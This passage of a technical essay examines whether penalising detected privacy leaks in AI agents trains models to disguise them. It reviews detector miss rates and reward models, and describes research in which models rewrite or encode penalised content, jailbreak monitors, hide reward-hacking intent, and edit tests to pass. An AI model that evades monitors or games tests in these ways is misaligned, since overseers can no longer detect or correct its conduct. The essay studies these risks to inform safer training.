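A detector that knows the protected values does much better. Ogundoyin and Ikram reused 485 AgentLeak scenarios, tracked one protected value in each, and searched for that exact value as well as for formats. Matching found it in 70,280 of 122,220 checks. Another 36,568 checks needed a semantic judge, and human annotators found 32 leaks in a sample of 299 of these. If that proportion held across all 36,568, they would contain about 3,900 leaks, and matching would have missed only about 5% of the total. This estimate is rough because the sample came from a separate run with the simplest arrangement of agents, and because simulated tools that return stored values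 probably account for some of the exact matches.

For the booking assistant, a scanner loaded with the patient's actual policy number should catch most leaks of that number, but it would be little help in detecting a leak of the fact that the patient has poor cover. Some models already leak mostly this second kind of information. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that Gemini 3.7 Flash passed identifiers such as account numbers to unauthorised agents in at most 3.7% of cases, but internal notes in 36.4% and criminal history in 63.6%.

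### Channels outside the scan

AgentLeak also measures leaks in unscanned channels. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran their scenarios on five models from 2024, with one agent coordinating and another doing the work, and recorded 4,979 runs. Sensitive information leaked into the final output in 27.2% of runs, into shared memory in 46.7%, and into messages between the agents in 68.8%. Half of the scenarios involved an attacker, but the rates were almost the same without one, at 26.6% for final outputs and 69.3% for messages between agents.

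A scan of final outputs alone would have passed 41.7% of all runs despite a leak elsewhere in the run. Since only 68.9% of runs leaked, the scan would have missed about 60% of the leaking runs, not 41.7% of violations as the paper states.

The evidence on other channels is thinner. In samples of 100 scenarios per model, agents sent sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 74%, but its logs contained sensitive data in 85%. The figure for logs was higher because the model mentioned information in its reasoning that it then left out of the tool call. For tool outputs and saved files, the paper has only a demonstration with one run per model.

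Scanning only final outputs can make a leak problem look nearly solved when it isn't. One of the defences in AgentLeak, a filter on final outputs, cut leaks there from 48% to 1% on a set of scenarios without attackers, but leaks through the internal channels stayed at 31%.

Some of these internal leaks never reach anyone outside the system. AgentLeak counts any sharing that the task did not require, even between two agents that belong to the same company. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the stricter standard by arguing that internal messages can end up in logs or in an attacker's hands. If the booking assistant sent the policy number to a calendar agent, AgentLeak would record a leak even though the clinic would not learn the number.

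### Errors of semantic judges

Semantic judges catch much of what pattern matching misses, but they also make errors. AgentLeak's judge is Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, and its detector reports a leak when the judge's score exceeds 0.72. At that threshold, it missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean segments (a second table in the paper gives 6.2%). Lowering the threshold to 0.60 reduced misses to 2.8% but raised false alarms to 12.4%. At 0.85, it missed 21.3% of leaks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of clean segments.

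A domain expert also reviewed 100 leaks the system had detected and agreed with 94 of them. The expert saw no text that the system had not flagged, so the review is evidence about false alarms but not misses.

The 7.4% miss rate has a narrow scope. El Yagoubi and colleagues calibrated the judge only on English text. AgentLeak's scenarios include attacks that use encoding to evade detection, but the paper does not record their results separately. The miss rate therefore mainly describes reworded disclosures, and encoded ones call for different tests.

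A miss rate measured with one judge does not carry over to another. Ogundoyin and Ikram tried AgentLeak's threshold of 0.72 with a different judge, Mistral Small 24B, on their sample of uncertain cases. It missed 6 of the 32 leaks, or 18.75%. With a threshold of 0.50, it missed only 2. Both rates are imprecise because there were so few leaks, but a developer who had assumed a 7.4% miss rate at the 0.72 threshold would probably have been far off.

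Comparisons with human readers vary even more. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), another benchmark for agents, the judge agreed with human annotators on 95.5% of 157 protected attributes. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.887. *AgentCIScope* attributes this agreement to clear rules about what each agent may share and to the judge's practice of pointing to the leaked content.

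*BodhiPromptShield* (2026) reports a much worse result. The researchers put text through privacy filters and used a judge to assess whether a reader would still learn the protected fact. A person then answered the same question for 102 items without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their agreement was barely above chance (κ of about 0.1), and the best of three further judges reached only 0.491. The person's answers indicated that filtering substantially reduced what a reader could learn, the opposite of what the original judge's verdicts had suggested. Judging whether a reader could infer a fact is probably harder than checking for a listed attribute, which may explain much of the difference from AgentCIScope.

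General safety classifiers can't replace a judge that is given a specific question. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) tested two of them on semantic leaks and measured F1, a score that combines precision with recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.01 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 0.17.

### From a flagged rate to a leak rate

A developer who knows a detector's miss rate can correct for it. If the detector flags F leaks, misses a share m of all leaks and raises no false alarms, the true number is

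L = F / (1 − m)

Suppose the booking assistant writes 1,000 messages and a scanner flags 36 of them. If the scanner misses 82% of leaks, as markers and formats together did on AgentLeak's test set, the true number of leaks is 36 / 0.18 = 200.

The 82% is an average over different forms of disclosure. In general,

m = Σ sₖmₖ

where sₖ is the share of leaks that take form k and mₖ is the detector's miss rate for that form. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the scanner catches every message that quotes the policy and none that rewords it. Then 36 of the 200 leaks are quotations, 164 are rewordings, and m is 0.18 × 0 + 0.82 × 1 = 0.82.

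The developer then trains the assistant with a leak penalty based on this scanner, and the number of flagged messages falls from 36 to 2. The same correction gives about 11 leaks (2 / 0.18), but two flagged messages are compatible with very different outcomes. The table lists four, with the number of messages a semantic judge would flag in each if it had AgentLeak's error rates (7.4% missed and 4.8% false alarms) and could not read encoded text.

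| What training changed | Quoted | Reworded | Encoded | True leaks | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks of both kinds mostly stopped | 2 | 9 | 0 | 11 | 58 |
| Only the quoting stopped | 2 | 164 | 0 | 166 | 194 |
| Quotations became rewordings | 2 | 198 | 0 | 200 | 224 |
| Quotations became encoded | 2 | 164 | 34 | 200 | 194 |

The estimate of 11 is right only in the first row, where training reduced both forms in the same proportion. In the other rows, the scanner catches each form at the same rate as before, but the mix has changed, so its overall miss rate has risen to about 99%. The result in the second row does not require the assistant to learn any disguise. It has stopped quoting the policy, as the penalty was meant to make it do, and still rewords it as before.

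The semantic judge separates the first row from the others, since it would flag 58 messages there and about 200 in each of the rest. It does not separate the second row from the fourth, because it would flag 194 messages in both, although the assistant has withheld 34 items in one and encoded them in the other. Correcting for the judge's known error rates does not help, because those rates come from text in which encoded leaks were absent or uncounted. To get a usable miss rate, the developer would have to measure it again on messages from the trained model, including a sample that neither detector flagged.

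## The argument that penalties favour disguised leaks

A leak penalty discourages a model from disclosing protected items in forms that the detector recognises. The argument that it also teaches the model to disclose them in other forms has five premises:

1. The detector misses some forms of disclosure.
2. The training reward pays for something that disclosure serves.
3. The model sometimes produces a form that the detector misses.
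4. The training update then favours that form over withholding.
5. The habit carries over to new protected items and new settings.

If the first four premises hold, the model learns to disguise the items in its training data. If the fifth also holds, this becomes a problem in deployment, where most items will be new. Each premise holds in some training runs and fails in others, so the argument can't show that leak penalties teach disguise in general. But a developer can use it to decide what to check about a particular run.

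### When a disguise pays

Let v be the reward that the booking assistant gains by conveying the protected item, λ the size of the penalty, and p the chance that the detector flags the form it uses. The point for a successful booking is the same whether or not the assistant discloses anything, so it drops out of the comparison. Withholding then earns 0 and a disguised disclosure earns v − pλ on average. Disguise does better when

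v > pλ

With v = 1, λ = 1 and p = 0.5, the disguise earns 0.5 on average, while withholding earns 0. If the developer raises λ to 3, the disguise earns −0.5 on average, which is less than withholding earns.

A larger penalty doesn't discourage every disguised leak, though. With v = 1 and λ = 3, any form that the detector flags less than a third of the time still has a positive expected reward. If the detector never flags a form, p is 0 and the size of the penalty makes no difference.

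When v and p are both 0, disguise and withholding tie. When v is 0 and p is even slightly above 0, disguise does worse than withholding. The penalty alone therefore gives the model a reason to stop disclosing the item openly, but no reason to encode it.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) is the closest published test of this comparison, though it concerns lies rather than leaks. The researchers trained models on about 65,000 examples in which a user asks about something in the model's instructions, such as a fault in an app, and the model can answer truthfully or falsely. They used a detector based on the model's internal activations to check for lies. They based the training reward on a scale that gave 2 to a lie the detector missed, 1 to the truth and −1 to a lie it caught. On this scale v is 1 and λ is 3, so lying should score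 higher on average than telling the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies.

The detector did better than that, catching between about 35% and 99.8% of lies, depending on how many false alarms the researchers allowed. At a catch rate of 70%, a lie should have earned −0.1 on average and the truth 1. But with a detector of about that quality and a weak KL term, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. The model had moved to lies that the detector missed, so p fell during training. A developer who puts a value of p measured before training into the formula can therefore get the wrong answer, because the outcome depends on how often the detector catches the least detectable lies the model can find.

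In the same experiments, Cundy and Gleave also found that reinforcement learning led to truthful answers when the detector caught enough lies or the KL term was strong enough, even though an undetected lie still earned a higher reward.

### Random and systematic misses

Pattern-based detectors miss some disclosures even before a model is trained against them, with published miss rates of roughly 5% to 80%. One objection is that a developer can use a better detector, such as a semantic judge combined with a scanner that searches for the actual policy number.

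How much this helps depends on the kind of mistake the detector makes. Suppose a semantic judge misses 7.4% of leaks, as AgentLeak's did. If its mistakes are random, it has a 92.6% chance of catching any given leak, whatever its form. With v = 1, a penalty of 1.1 then makes every disguise a net loss on average. But the judge might catch every ordinary rewording and always miss one unusual form that makes up 7.4% of leaks. The miss rate would be the same, but p would be 0 for that form, so no penalty would deter the model from using it.

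Detectors tend to make systematic mistakes. A string match gives the same result on the same text every time, and a judge that misclassifies one indirect description will probably misclassify similar ones. A better detector still helps because it misses fewer forms of leak, and some of those it misses may be so unnatural that the model never produces them.

### What disclosure could earn

The strongest objection to the argument is that v is 0 for many leaks. For example, the clinic can book the appointment without the policy number, so the assistant gains nothing by disguising it to get past the detector.

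Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction for rewards on the chain of thought, which they class as aligned with the task reward, orthogonal to it or in conflict with it. In the reward comparison, a penalty conflicts with the task reward when the forbidden content raises the model's score (v is positive), is orthogonal when the content doesn't affect the score (v is 0), and is aligned when the content would lower the score even without the penalty (v is negative). The penalty would be aligned, for example, if another grader marked the assistant down for oversharing.

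One penalty can fall into different classes depending on which text it covers. Suppose the assistant must choose between four clinics, the patient's policy covers only one of them, and the developer penalises any mention of the policy in the chain of thought. The assistant picks the right clinic every time if it reasons about the policy, but only a quarter of the time if it has to guess, so the forbidden reasoning is worth v = 0.75. The same penalty on the email to the clinic would be orthogonal, because the clinic doesn't need to know why the assistant chose it.

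This makes the premise more plausible for reasoning than for outgoing messages. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes reinforcement learning as effectively a search for the chains of thought that most help the model reach a high-reward answer. A penalty on useful reasoning works against that search, unless the model can do without the reasoning or work it out internally. An email usually doesn't help the model reach an answer. Its reward depends on its effect on the recipient, and most developers would not knowingly reward an improper disclosure. In their keyword-based training, Lan and colleagues rewarded appropriate information and penalised only the rest, which probably kept v close to 0.

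But v can be positive without anyone intending it. A grader that scores messages for helpfulness may prefer detailed ones, and detailed messages are more likely to mention the patient's cover. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this kind of correlation is enough. They define a trait as any measurable property of a model's outputs and derive how its average level T changes in one training step:

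ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in an output, and ω is the output's probability after the step divided by its probability before. If the step favours outputs with more of the trait, the covariance is positive and the trait spreads, even if nobody rewards it. The formula is a version of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which describes how an inherited trait spreads through a population. The Price equation has a second term for changes in s itself, which is zero for traits that one can read off the output.

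In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and only correct answers earned reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in tests. When they were right 25% of the time or less, wrong suggestions had almost no effect. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so following these suggestions earned no more reward than guessing.

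The researchers propose to suppress an unwanted trait by subtracting λs from the reward, which is a leak penalty with a perfect detector. A real detector measures only part of s. If detailed messages score higher, a penalty based on a word list removes the details that match the list, but other details still earn reward. The assistant then has a reason to reword the patient's cover but much less reason to encode the policy number, because a scrambled number does not make a message look thorough.

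### Finding a form the detector misses

The objection to the third premise is that the model may never sample a disguise, in which case training cannot favour it. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that appeared in no output could not spread, no matter how strongly it would have correlated with reward.

This objection does not apply to plain rewording, because AgentLeak's untrained models already wrote many disclosures that pattern matching missed, by summarising records in ordinary language. An encoding that a recipient could read is much less likely to arise by chance, so the objection is strongest against the claim that people worry about most, that penalties teach models to encode what they leak.

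Work on mathematics supports the objection. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, examined the training of a seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model, and grouped 30 competition problems by how often the model solved them before training. Training greatly improved results on the easiest group, but the model still failed all 32 final attempts at most of the problems it had failed in all 32 initial attempts. However, some longer runs elsewhere have produced models that reliably solve tasks their starting versions never solved in testing.

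A behaviour doesn't have to be common at the start, however. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, first used tampered training examples to teach two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, to consult an outside program controlled by an attacker. Afterwards, the attack worked in at most 0.2% of cases. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, because the program gave correct answers and consulting it earned more reward than the model's own attempts. Zhang had planted the behaviour, so the result shows how fast training can amplify a rare behaviour that earns more reward, but not how a model would develop such a behaviour on its own.

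Cundy and Gleave found that exploration made a large difference. Their models learned to evade the detector under reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out its own answers. When they instead trained models on a fixed set of paired answers, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detector accuracies. A model that doesn't write its own answers during training has much less chance to discover what the detector misses.

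The evidence on a separate question, whether models can disguise text when they try, has changed quickly. In tests from August 2025, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o to solve hard science problems while making their reasoning look as if it concerned another subject. The models could not get past even weaker monitors without losing much of their accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker monitors, scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. However, the instructions had been tuned for a different model, and the three models had not been trained to evade detection.

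Those results are now mostly outdated, since Claude Opus 4.5 could hide short sequences of digits in Karpov's 2026 tests. They were also about doing difficult reasoning in disguised text, which a leak does not require.

A later experiment was meant to produce encoded reasoning through training pressure instead of instructions. It gave open-weight models from OpenAI two problems at once. Each correct answer earned one point (v = 1), and a monitor that read the chain of thought could deduct up to half a point (λ = 0.5) for suspected work on the second problem. Solving the second problem therefore earned more points than withholding work on it, even if the monitor caught the model every time.

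The models learned to solve both problems with little suspicion from the monitor, but they did so without encoding anything. They worked through the second problem in plain language. A person reading the text would have seen immediately what the model was doing, but its wording led the monitor to judge it harmless, which the researchers call monitor jailbreaking. The models' answers depended on this reasoning, because accuracy on the second problem fell to zero when the researchers kept the text and substituted a different question.

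The researchers concluded that encoding takes more training pressure than swaying a monitor does. That seems right for the monitors they used, but it doesn't directly apply to a pattern-based detector, which has no judgment to sway. The easiest way to evade a word list is probably to use a synonym. Models got past the weakest of the three monitors soonest, and no model trained against the strongest got past it in the time allowed. However, text that one model had learned to write against the weakest monitor also got the lowest suspicion score from the strongest in 63% of cases. A reader of the results objected that a weak monitor will tend to bring out weak strategies, and the experiment leaves open the reader's suggestion that a monitor nobody can persuade might still push a model towards encoding.

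Some agents look for another route when a control blocks them, even without leak-penalty training. In *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data*, Markovic (2026) reports November tests by the security lab Irregular in which agents with few safeguards got past a string-matching control in 107 of 120 runs.

### What breaks a tie

Suppose the detector misses one form of leak and the model sometimes produces it. If v is clearly positive, the training update favours that form over withholding the information. The case v = 0 is harder because both then earn the same reward.

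Even then, disguise can become more common, because training takes probability away from open disclosure and shares it between the alternatives. Suppose the assistant starts out quoting the policy number in 60% of messages, withholding it in 39% and disguising it in 1%. The detector flags every quotation and no disguise, with λ = 1 and β = 0.1. The formula for the best possible trade-off with the KL term, in which each starting probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), gives these results:

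| Reward for conveying the number (v) | Quoted | Withheld | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.1% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 20.8% | 79.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.6% |

In the first row, disguised messages become two and a half times as common, although nothing rewards them over withholding. Disguised and withheld messages both become more common as quotation declines, and the ratio between them stays at 1 to 39. Someone who counted only the disguised messages could mistake their increase for a learned preference. The other rows show a real preference, and a reward of half a point is enough to make disguise the usual outcome.

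*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a similar contrast for training with unreliable graders. It divides answers into good and bad, and finds that without a KL term the bad ones either disappear or take over completely, depending on which side of a threshold the grader falls. With any KL term, however small, training settles into a stable mixture of good and bad answers. If the KL coefficient β is tiny, the mixture can still consist almost entirely of bad answers.

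Real training algorithms may treat small differences less gently than the table suggests. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which several of these studies used, samples a group of outputs for each prompt and compares each output's reward with the group's average. Soubki and colleagues give the usual form of the comparison:

A = (r − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is its standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Outputs with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

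Suppose that in a group of eight messages, four quote the number and earn 0, while three withhold it, one disguises it, and all four of these earn 1. The four quotations get an A of −1 and the others get +1, so the update makes both withholding and disguise more likely. Later in training, a group might contain seven withheld messages and one disguised. With v = 0, all eight earn 1, so every A is 0 and the group has no effect on the model. The pressure towards disguise therefore stops when the rewards tie exactly.

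Now let v be 0.1. The disguised message earns 1.1, so its A is about +2.6, while each of the others gets about −0.4. If v is only 0.01, the results are almost the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes most of the difference in scale. Once open disclosure has disappeared and no bigger difference remains in the group, a grader's slight preference for a little more detail could therefore have nearly as much influence as a strong one. Random noise in the rewards is amplified in the same way, but it sometimes favours disguise and sometimes favours withholding.

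If withholding and disguising are tied, chance could also decide between them. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that, under certain conditions on the learning rate and the length of outputs, GRPO and two related algorithms end up putting nearly all of a prompt's probability on a single strategy. A strategy here is a group of outputs that training tends to strengthen or weaken together, and in mathematics these groups largely match different methods of solving a problem. If the same happened with disclosure, the assistant would end up either withholding almost every time or disguising almost every time.

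Withholding would probably take over. If chance alone moves the shares, they stay the same on average, so a disguise that makes up 2.5% of messages would take over in about one run in 40. That risk is small for one developer but not negligible across many runs.

A KL term reduces this risk but doesn't always remove it. Huang, Xu and Li show that when the gap in reward between the best strategy and the next best is large enough relative to β, the optimum is again almost entirely one strategy. This result does not apply to an exact tie, but it does apply if v is positive and β is small, as in the last row of the table.

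Exact ties are probably rare, because most training also uses other graders, and many of these would lower the score of an encoding. A grader that checks writing quality might deduct 0.1 for an odd string of characters, which would lower the disguised share in the first row from 2.5% to about 0.9%. A limit on length would also favour leaving the item out. A fluent rewording would avoid both deductions and might gain from a grader that rewards detail.

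Experience at AI companies gives some further reason to doubt that exposing text to a grader always makes it harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses recent OpenAI models whose chain of thought was accidentally visible to graders during part of training, a mistake Anthropic had also made. OpenAI presented evidence that the exposure had not made its models' reasoning harder to monitor, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis.

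That is limited evidence about leak penalties. The graders could see the reasoning but were not necessarily looking for forbidden content in it, so λ may have been close to 0 for most of what the models wrote. *CoT Monitoring* reports that when developers deliberately penalised what a monitor found, light pressure improved behaviour while heavy pressure led models to hide their intent.

### New items and new settings

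A disguise that works only for the policy numbers in the training data would do little harm in deployment. Training on a narrow set of cases could well produce a disguise this limited, and even a broader one may weaken outside its original setting. After reinforcement learning, the behaviour that Zhang planted appeared in 40% to 98% of cases on familiar inputs and in 13% to 30% on held-out tests, which is still far above the starting rate of 0.2% or less. Skaf and colleagues likewise found that a learned substitution can extend to forbidden strings that training did not include.

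Developers usually train models on many kinds of task at once, and this affects which habits the models keep. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader wants and does that.

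A simpler model in *Physics of RL* shows the reasoning. It divides a model's outputs into those that involve reward-seeking and those that rely on habits specific to one environment. The expected reward in an environment is

R = qa + (1 − q)b

where q is the probability of reward-seeking, a is the average reward when the model does it, and b is the average reward when it does not. If a is larger than b, training raises q. It also raises b, because the model gets better at the specific task, and in a single environment b may catch up before reward-seeking has spread. With many environments, an improvement in reward-seeking in one of them also helps in the others, whereas the specific habits have to develop separately each time. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for it to win.

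The author warns against taking the model's details seriously. The model rests on assumptions, for example that every output either is or is not reward-seeking, and that the effects of different environments simply add up. Its main prediction also depends on reward-seeking having an advantage.

A model could learn a specific habit, such as using a substitute for one particular policy number, or a general habit of working out what the detector looks for and avoiding it. The general habit would carry over to new patients, new kinds of protected item and possibly new detectors. On this reasoning, varied training makes the general habit more likely and the specific one less likely.

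There is some direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make models attend more to their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo and OpenAI, studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favoured one behaviour and that some other authority, such as its users, favoured another. Later versions followed the grader more. The researchers suggest this is because following the grader reliably earns reward under almost any reward function.

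The finding may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Both results could be correct, since the two models were trained differently, but the second is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

A more basic problem with the premise is that withholding can also be a general strategy. The rule "leave out what the recipient doesn't need" works for any patient, clinic or detector, so varied training should favour it over item-specific habits for the same reason that such training favours evasion. Good habits can spread in this way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of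 tests, including some outside the areas used in training.

The variety of tasks therefore doesn't determine whether training favours evasion or withholding. That again depends on how v compares with pλ, now across the whole range of tasks. If disclosure earns nothing in nearly all of them, withholding is as good as evasion, easier to learn and already more common. If a substantial share of the tasks reward the model for using or conveying what the detector forbids, the model loses v each time it withholds, and a general skill at evasion would earn more.

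## Experiments in which penalised content was hidden

Most of the clear cases of models hiding penalised content come from training on the chain of thought, where keeping the forbidden content usually earns reward (v is positive). These experiments show what models can learn when hiding content increases reward, and they apply to training against leak detectors only to the extent that the settings are similar.

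### A string matcher on the reasoning

Skaf and colleagues came closest to a leak penalty, because their monitor was a pattern-based detector. It searched the model's reasoning for forbidden strings and reduced the reward when it found any:

r = r_task − p

Here r_task scores the final answer and p is the penalty for forbidden strings. The reward has the same form as r = t − λd, except that the penalty grows with the number of matches instead of depending on a yes-or-no verdict. The prompts did not ask the models to hide anything, so any disguise came from the training.

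In the first of three tasks, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, multiplied two numbers by breaking the problem into steps. The monitor penalised ways of writing the multiplication that were on a list, and Qwen switched to one that was not. The researchers extended the list, and Qwen switched again. For the third round, they had a language model suggest synonyms until the list held about 70 entries, but Qwen still used an unlisted one. The three rounds took roughly 60, 80 and 110 minutes of training, so the longer lists may have slowed the switch.

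All of these substitutes were close in meaning to the originals, and anyone who knows arithmetic could have followed the working. They would count as reworded disclosures in a message to somebody else.

The second task left less room for synonyms. The prompt gave the side a coin started on and then, for each flip, whether the coin landed on the same side as before or the other one. The same small model had to name the final side. The monitor penalised the words for the two sides and their abbreviations. In successful runs the model replaced them with arbitrary symbols, which differed between runs. These symbols are closer to a code, since they mean nothing on their own. The code is easy to break, though, because the prompt states the starting side and a reader can work out the rest.

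Skaf and colleagues then tested whether the model used the symbols. It answered 98% of 320 prompts correctly, and accuracy stayed at 98% when they wrote a neutral opening for the first line of its reasoning. When they instead put the same symbol in that line regardless of the coin's true state, accuracy fell to 56% with one symbol and 55% with the other.

A fixed symbol is correct about half the time by chance, and the model continued from it as if it were true. Accuracy near 50% is therefore what one would expect if the model relied on the symbols to reach its answers.

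### Names that training never penalised

In the third task, GenPRM-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, answered questions about what characters in short stories know or believe. The monitor penalised exact matches of the characters' whole names in the reasoning, much as a leak detector might search for patients' names. Some names appeared only in the test stories, so the monitor had never penalised them in training.

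The model's use of names dropped quickly on both sets of stories. Its answers got worse at first, then recovered as it began to refer to the characters in other ways. These substitutes became more common for new names almost as soon as for the penalised ones. The model had learned to avoid names in general, rather than memorising a replacement for each penalised name. If a leak penalty had the same effect, training the booking assistant on one set of patients could lead it to disguise the names of others.

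The evidence that the substitutes carried information is weaker here than in the coin task. The researchers labelled the reasoning by hand, and one of their labels covers text with no apparent pattern. In some printed examples the model seems to confuse the characters, and one example treats a character's name as a typo. The researchers ran the test with forced symbols only on the coin task. The recovery in the answers suggests that the substitutes helped, but the model could already do the task reasonably well before training, so some of its answers may not have depended on tracking the names.

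The penalty also didn't eliminate open use of the names, which settled at an intermediate rate that balanced the penalty against the model's score on the questions. A detector would still have fired occasionally, and a developer could easily have taken the reduced rate as partial success at withholding.

### What made substitution more likely

Only one of three coin-task runs converged on the full reward within six hours, even though the researchers had tuned the training at length. The model learned faster and more reliably when the prompt gave it a code, and faster when the researchers mixed ready-made examples of successful disguise into its training. Skaf and colleagues cautiously conclude that models of this kind have trouble finding a code by exploration alone. That fits the objection that training can't reinforce a disguise the model never samples. But in the arithmetic task, where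 a synonym existed, the model found one within a couple of hours.

They also arranged the training to help the model find a way to hide the penalised content. They encouraged varied outputs and introduced the penalties only after the model had begun to learn the task, because a model that could already do the task seemed to explore better. A deduction for very short responses stopped the model from avoiding the penalties by writing almost nothing.

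The story task needed similar help. In preliminary runs, the researchers added the score for avoiding names to the score for answering correctly, and the model wrote random text without names instead of answering the questions. They switched to the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low whenever either score is low. For two equally weighted scores of 1 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.55 but the harmonic mean is about 0.18. Without further safeguards, the reasoning also tended to collapse and the answers got worse.

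The same kind of penalty produced nonsense, collapsed reasoning or substitution, depending on the rest of the reward. Substitution appeared reliably only after the researchers prevented nonsense and collapsed reasoning. The booking reward has an easy honest solution that the coin task lacked, since the assistant can leave out the policy number.

Two accidents during the work are also relevant to leak detectors. The story model often put reasoning outside the section that the penalty covered, which leaked it through an unscanned channel without encoding it, and the researchers had to mark the boundary differently. In early runs, an instruction about how to format the answer also influenced how the model disguised names, so the researchers removed it. This suggests that a developer can't predict the form of a disguise from the penalty alone.

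Larger models may explore better. In one experiment by Schulz and colleagues, the prompt described a code for recording intermediate results while packing items, and the reward depended only on the final answer to a hidden problem. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 35 billion parameters, stayed at chance. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with 397 billion, reached 100% by step 30 and recorded its results in the code. Because the prompt supplied the code, the experiment doesn't show whether a large model would have done better on the coins. But it makes the failure of two out of three runs with a three-billion-parameter model less reassuring.

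The work of Skaf and colleagues is only a partial guide to leak penalties. They used a suitable detector but applied it to the model's reasoning, which the model writes for its own use.

### Hidden intent at OpenAI

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported an earlier and better-known result in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They describe it as the first experimental demonstration of models writing reasoning that conceals an intent to reward hack. Their monitor was GPT-4o, a language model that judged what the text meant, so using synonyms alone would not have reliably evaded it.

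OpenAI researchers first used the monitor only to observe. While they were training a frontier model on coding tasks, the model found two tricks that made its work pass the tests in nearly every environment. A monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions caught 95% of these cases, compared with 60% for one that read only the actions and final outputs. Because the first monitor detected so many cases, penalising whatever it finds is an obvious next step.

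For that experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced agent to make a set of failing software tests pass. Its instructions forbade editing the tests, but the researchers left it able to do so. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests as the agent had left them but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes. This measure did not depend on the monitor, which in this experiment read only the agent's reasoning.

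Without a penalty, the agent cheated more and more as training went on, and it stated its plan openly in its reasoning. Halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every case. A second agent earned reward only if the tests passed and the monitor flagged no cheating. This agent cheated less and wrote more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share the monitor caught fell to nearly zero.

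The penalty therefore stopped some of the cheating, as a developer would want, but it also hid nearly all the rest. The researchers could tell these effects apart only because they had a separate measure of cheating.

### How the result depended on the amount of training

Baker and colleagues showed that the penalty helped more early in training than late. They compared training against the monitor with using it as a gate, where they sampled solutions from an agent until the monitor accepted one, up to 32 attempts. They gated both agents, so the one trained without the penalty also benefited from the monitor.

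Early on, the penalised agent produced more genuine solutions than the other agent and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, the rate at which its cheating solutions got past the gate began to rise quickly, while the other agent's rate stayed low.

The gate had a different drawback. By the middle of training, the agent without a penalty often used up all 32 attempts without producing anything the monitor would accept. A booking assistant that failed this way would leave many appointments unmade, which would be annoying but visible. The penalised agent almost always got something past the monitor, and the developer would have had no sign that some of it was cheating.

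Baker and colleagues could have used their separate measure to stop training before the turning point, but a team with only the detector in the reward could not locate that point. The timing in this experiment also can't serve as a general rule, since a quarter of this training run need not correspond to any particular amount of training elsewhere.

### What the agent hid

The penalised agent's reasoning looked like ordinary debugging. In a printed example, it considers which part of the code might be at fault, then changes a test so that the test passes regardless. The experiment does not show that the innocent-looking text encoded the plan. Schulz and colleagues point out that the researchers did not show that the agent used the suppressed reasoning for any computation. Editing a test takes little thought, so the agent may have learned to cheat without writing about it.

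Baker and colleagues acknowledge that hacks this simple were possible only because the monitor did not see the agent's actions. They say more complicated hacks might be harder to carry out without explicit reasoning, but expect models to get better at this as they become more capable. A comparable leak detector would scan the assistant's private notes but not its email. The assistant could then stop mentioning the policy number in its notes and keep sending it by email, without encoding it in either place.

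Compared with the coin task, this setting's detector is less similar to a leak penalty's, but its incentive is more similar. The agent could avoid the penalty by behaving well, just as the booking assistant can avoid it by withholding information, and some of the improvement was genuine. But cheating was an easy way to pass the tests, so v was clearly positive, and the agent had no secret to send.

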